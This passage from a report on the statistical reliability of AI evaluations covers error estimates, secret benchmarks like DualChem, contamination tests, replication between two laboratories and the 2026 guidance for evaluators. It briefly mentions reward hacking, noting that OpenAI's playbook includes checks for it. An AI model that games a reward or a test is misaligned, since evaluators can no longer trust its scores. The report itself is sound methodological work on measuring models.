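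A result that nobody else can repeat deserves less weight, because readers can't tell how much of it is due to the evaluator's choices. But an evaluator can publish the data needed to estimate much of the error without giving away any secrets. The engineer could release a table that identifies her 100 faults only by number, with an ID for the program each fault came from and each judge's verdict on each run. Anyone could then use it to calculate the clustered standard error, compare two agents on the same faults, and see how often the judges disagree. The table would contain no code, no prompts and nothing about how the model works.

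An outsider couldn't find the six badly described faults without reading the tasks. Confidentiality is a poor reason for leaving out an error bar, but it can justify hiding a test's content, in which case someone with access has to check that content.

### Checking a test that has to stay secret

Evaluators also have reason to keep their own tasks secret, because developers may train on published ones, deliberately or not. The American government's testing centre, called CAISI earlier in this report, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. Scale's Max Fenkell says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that it was essential that models had never seen the questions and that the data stay private.

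The best models answered about 67% of DualChem's questions correctly. With 600 independent questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so outsiders can calculate an interval of roughly ±4 points, but they can't tell how many questions are faulty. Experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, but expert review can miss faults, as it did when developers reviewed SWE-bench Verified and missed many bad tasks.

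The owner of such a test could let an outside chemist read 60 of the 600 questions, chosen at random, under a confidentiality agreement. If the chemist found no faults, and would have noticed any that were there, the owner could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the questions are faulty. The chemist could publish that figure without publishing any of the questions.

Releasing those 60 questions publicly would let more people check them. The owner could also test for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts, as Epoch does. But 60 questions are too few to detect a small effect. For a model near 67%, the difference between the two parts has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so the public score would have to be about 13 points higher for the gap to be statistically significant.

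Another remedy is to bring the models to the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a voluntary programme in which NIST tests submitted models on data that their developers can't see. NIST is starting with few models and tasks and warns against reading too much into the early results. The programme makes contamination less likely and tests every model under the same conditions, but it can't show whether another laboratory would get the same scores, because only NIST runs the test.

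### Two laboratories and one model

Having a second laboratory repeat an evaluation is a demanding test of its reliability, because the second laboratory will unknowingly make many small choices differently. Ghosh and colleagues compared scores that different organisations had already published. Such a comparison is more useful if the laboratories plan it so that they can find out why their scores differ.

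Suppose two laboratories each run the company's agent once on the same 100 faults. Their scores could still differ by luck, though not because of the choice of faults. If luck contributes 0.06 to the variance of a single result, as in the engineer's table of ten models, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 6-point gap could be due to luck alone. If each laboratory runs the agent five times on each fault, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and a 6-point gap would almost certainly come from something the laboratories did differently.

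They could then exchange their stored patches and have each laboratory's judge grade the other's. If the gap disappears when one judge grades all the patches, the judges caused it. If it remains, the cause lies in how the patches were produced, and the laboratories can exchange prompts, harnesses and resource limits one at a time to find it. Regrading takes little effort, so it makes sense to start there.

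They should also check that they tested the same thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, warns that different providers may serve one model with materially different capabilities. (The network brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.)

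The guide recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, which is right for ranking them. In a comparison of two laboratories, though, a shared judge's bias would go undetected because it would affect both scores. Laboratories that want to test reliability should therefore grade once with their own judges and once with a shared one.

The guide's recommended check for a badly served model is also too weak. It recommends that evaluators check whether their results on "exploratory" items broadly match the developer's published scores, and suggests that this set might have two to five items. Even five items will reveal little more than a model that has stopped working. An agent that really repairs 70% of faults has a 16% chance of passing two or fewer out of five, and one that has dropped to 50% has an even chance of passing at least three.

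Using the developer's score as the standard is also risky. If evaluators look for mistakes only while their result differs from it, they will remove the errors that cause the difference and keep the ones they share with the developer.

### Which rules require an error estimate?

Guidance for evaluators has multiplied in 2026, and it is more demanding about describing a method than about estimating its error.

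| Guidance | Error estimate | Description of the method |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft | Covers statistical analysis and uncertainty | Settings, protocol and qualified claims |
| OpenAI's playbook | Not on its list of details to report | Claim, system tested, budget, elicitation and validity checks |
| The network's guide | Standard errors or intervals "should" accompany results | Settings, versions, full logs |

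NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft of AI 800-2 from 30 January to 31 March 2026. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft names randomness in a model's answers and the choice of items as sources of variation, and notes that prompt format and the task environment may add variation that the analysis doesn't account for. It treats the number of trials per item as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a fundamental requirement and ask for the variance between runs on each task as well as the average. They also consider transcripts a precondition for any meaningful safety evaluation of agents, whereas the draft lists releasing them as an emerging practice.

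These requests seem reasonable for agents, although five runs per task, the number Princeton uses, would be wasteful for an evaluator who could spend those runs on new items. A rule that required an estimate of the run-to-run variation, and left the number of runs to the evaluator, would get most of the benefit. (CAISSI's other statistical report, AI 800-3, offers methods for this kind of analysis.)

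OpenAI's playbook covers systematic error well. It includes checks for reward hacking, contamination and similar problems, and recommends that evaluators state when a score is only a lower bound. But an evaluator could report everything on the playbook's reporting list after running the test only once. The list includes the number of attempts, so readers would at least know this.

The network's guide comes closest to requiring an error estimate. It also recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items a comparison needs, checking the judge against people on a representative sample, and keeping the judge's logs along with the model's. However, it doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of agents mainly to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to them too. Evaluators need guidance most when testing agents, because that is where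 runs differ most and harnesses matter most.

The guide's advice on elicitation can even increase random error. It rightly requires evaluators to choose prompts on one set of items and report the score on another, and suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With the company's 100 faults, only 20 to 30 would remain for the final score, raising the standard error from 4.6 points to between 8 and 10. A footnote allows a smaller tuning share when evaluators have very many items. For a small test, reversing the proportions would often be better, since using 75 faults for the final score would give a standard error of 5.3 points.

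None of the three documents is binding. The guide notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility is hard to demonstrate without running something twice, so in practice this may be the strongest demand for a reliability estimate, even though it doesn't name a standard error. More guidance is on the way, because NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked on 24 November for comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do something. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

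### Who pays for the second run?

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Ten runs of five systems on Epoch's benchmark of open conjectures would cost a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. Two former officials say its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House.

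It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The lack of publication may hinder the checking of evaluations more than the small budget does, because people outside the government can find and correct measurement errors only in reports they can see.

Evaluators have a conflict of interest when the developer they assess pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, for evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. The developer would still control access, so an evaluator who wants to be invited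 back would have a reason to be lenient about doubtful cases.

Publishing the item-level results would also help with this. It costs little and would let readers see how many cases were doubtful and whether the conclusion depends on them. The network's guide leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. Rerunning the judge on stored answers and releasing a coded table of results are good candidates, because neither requires another run of the model being evaluated.
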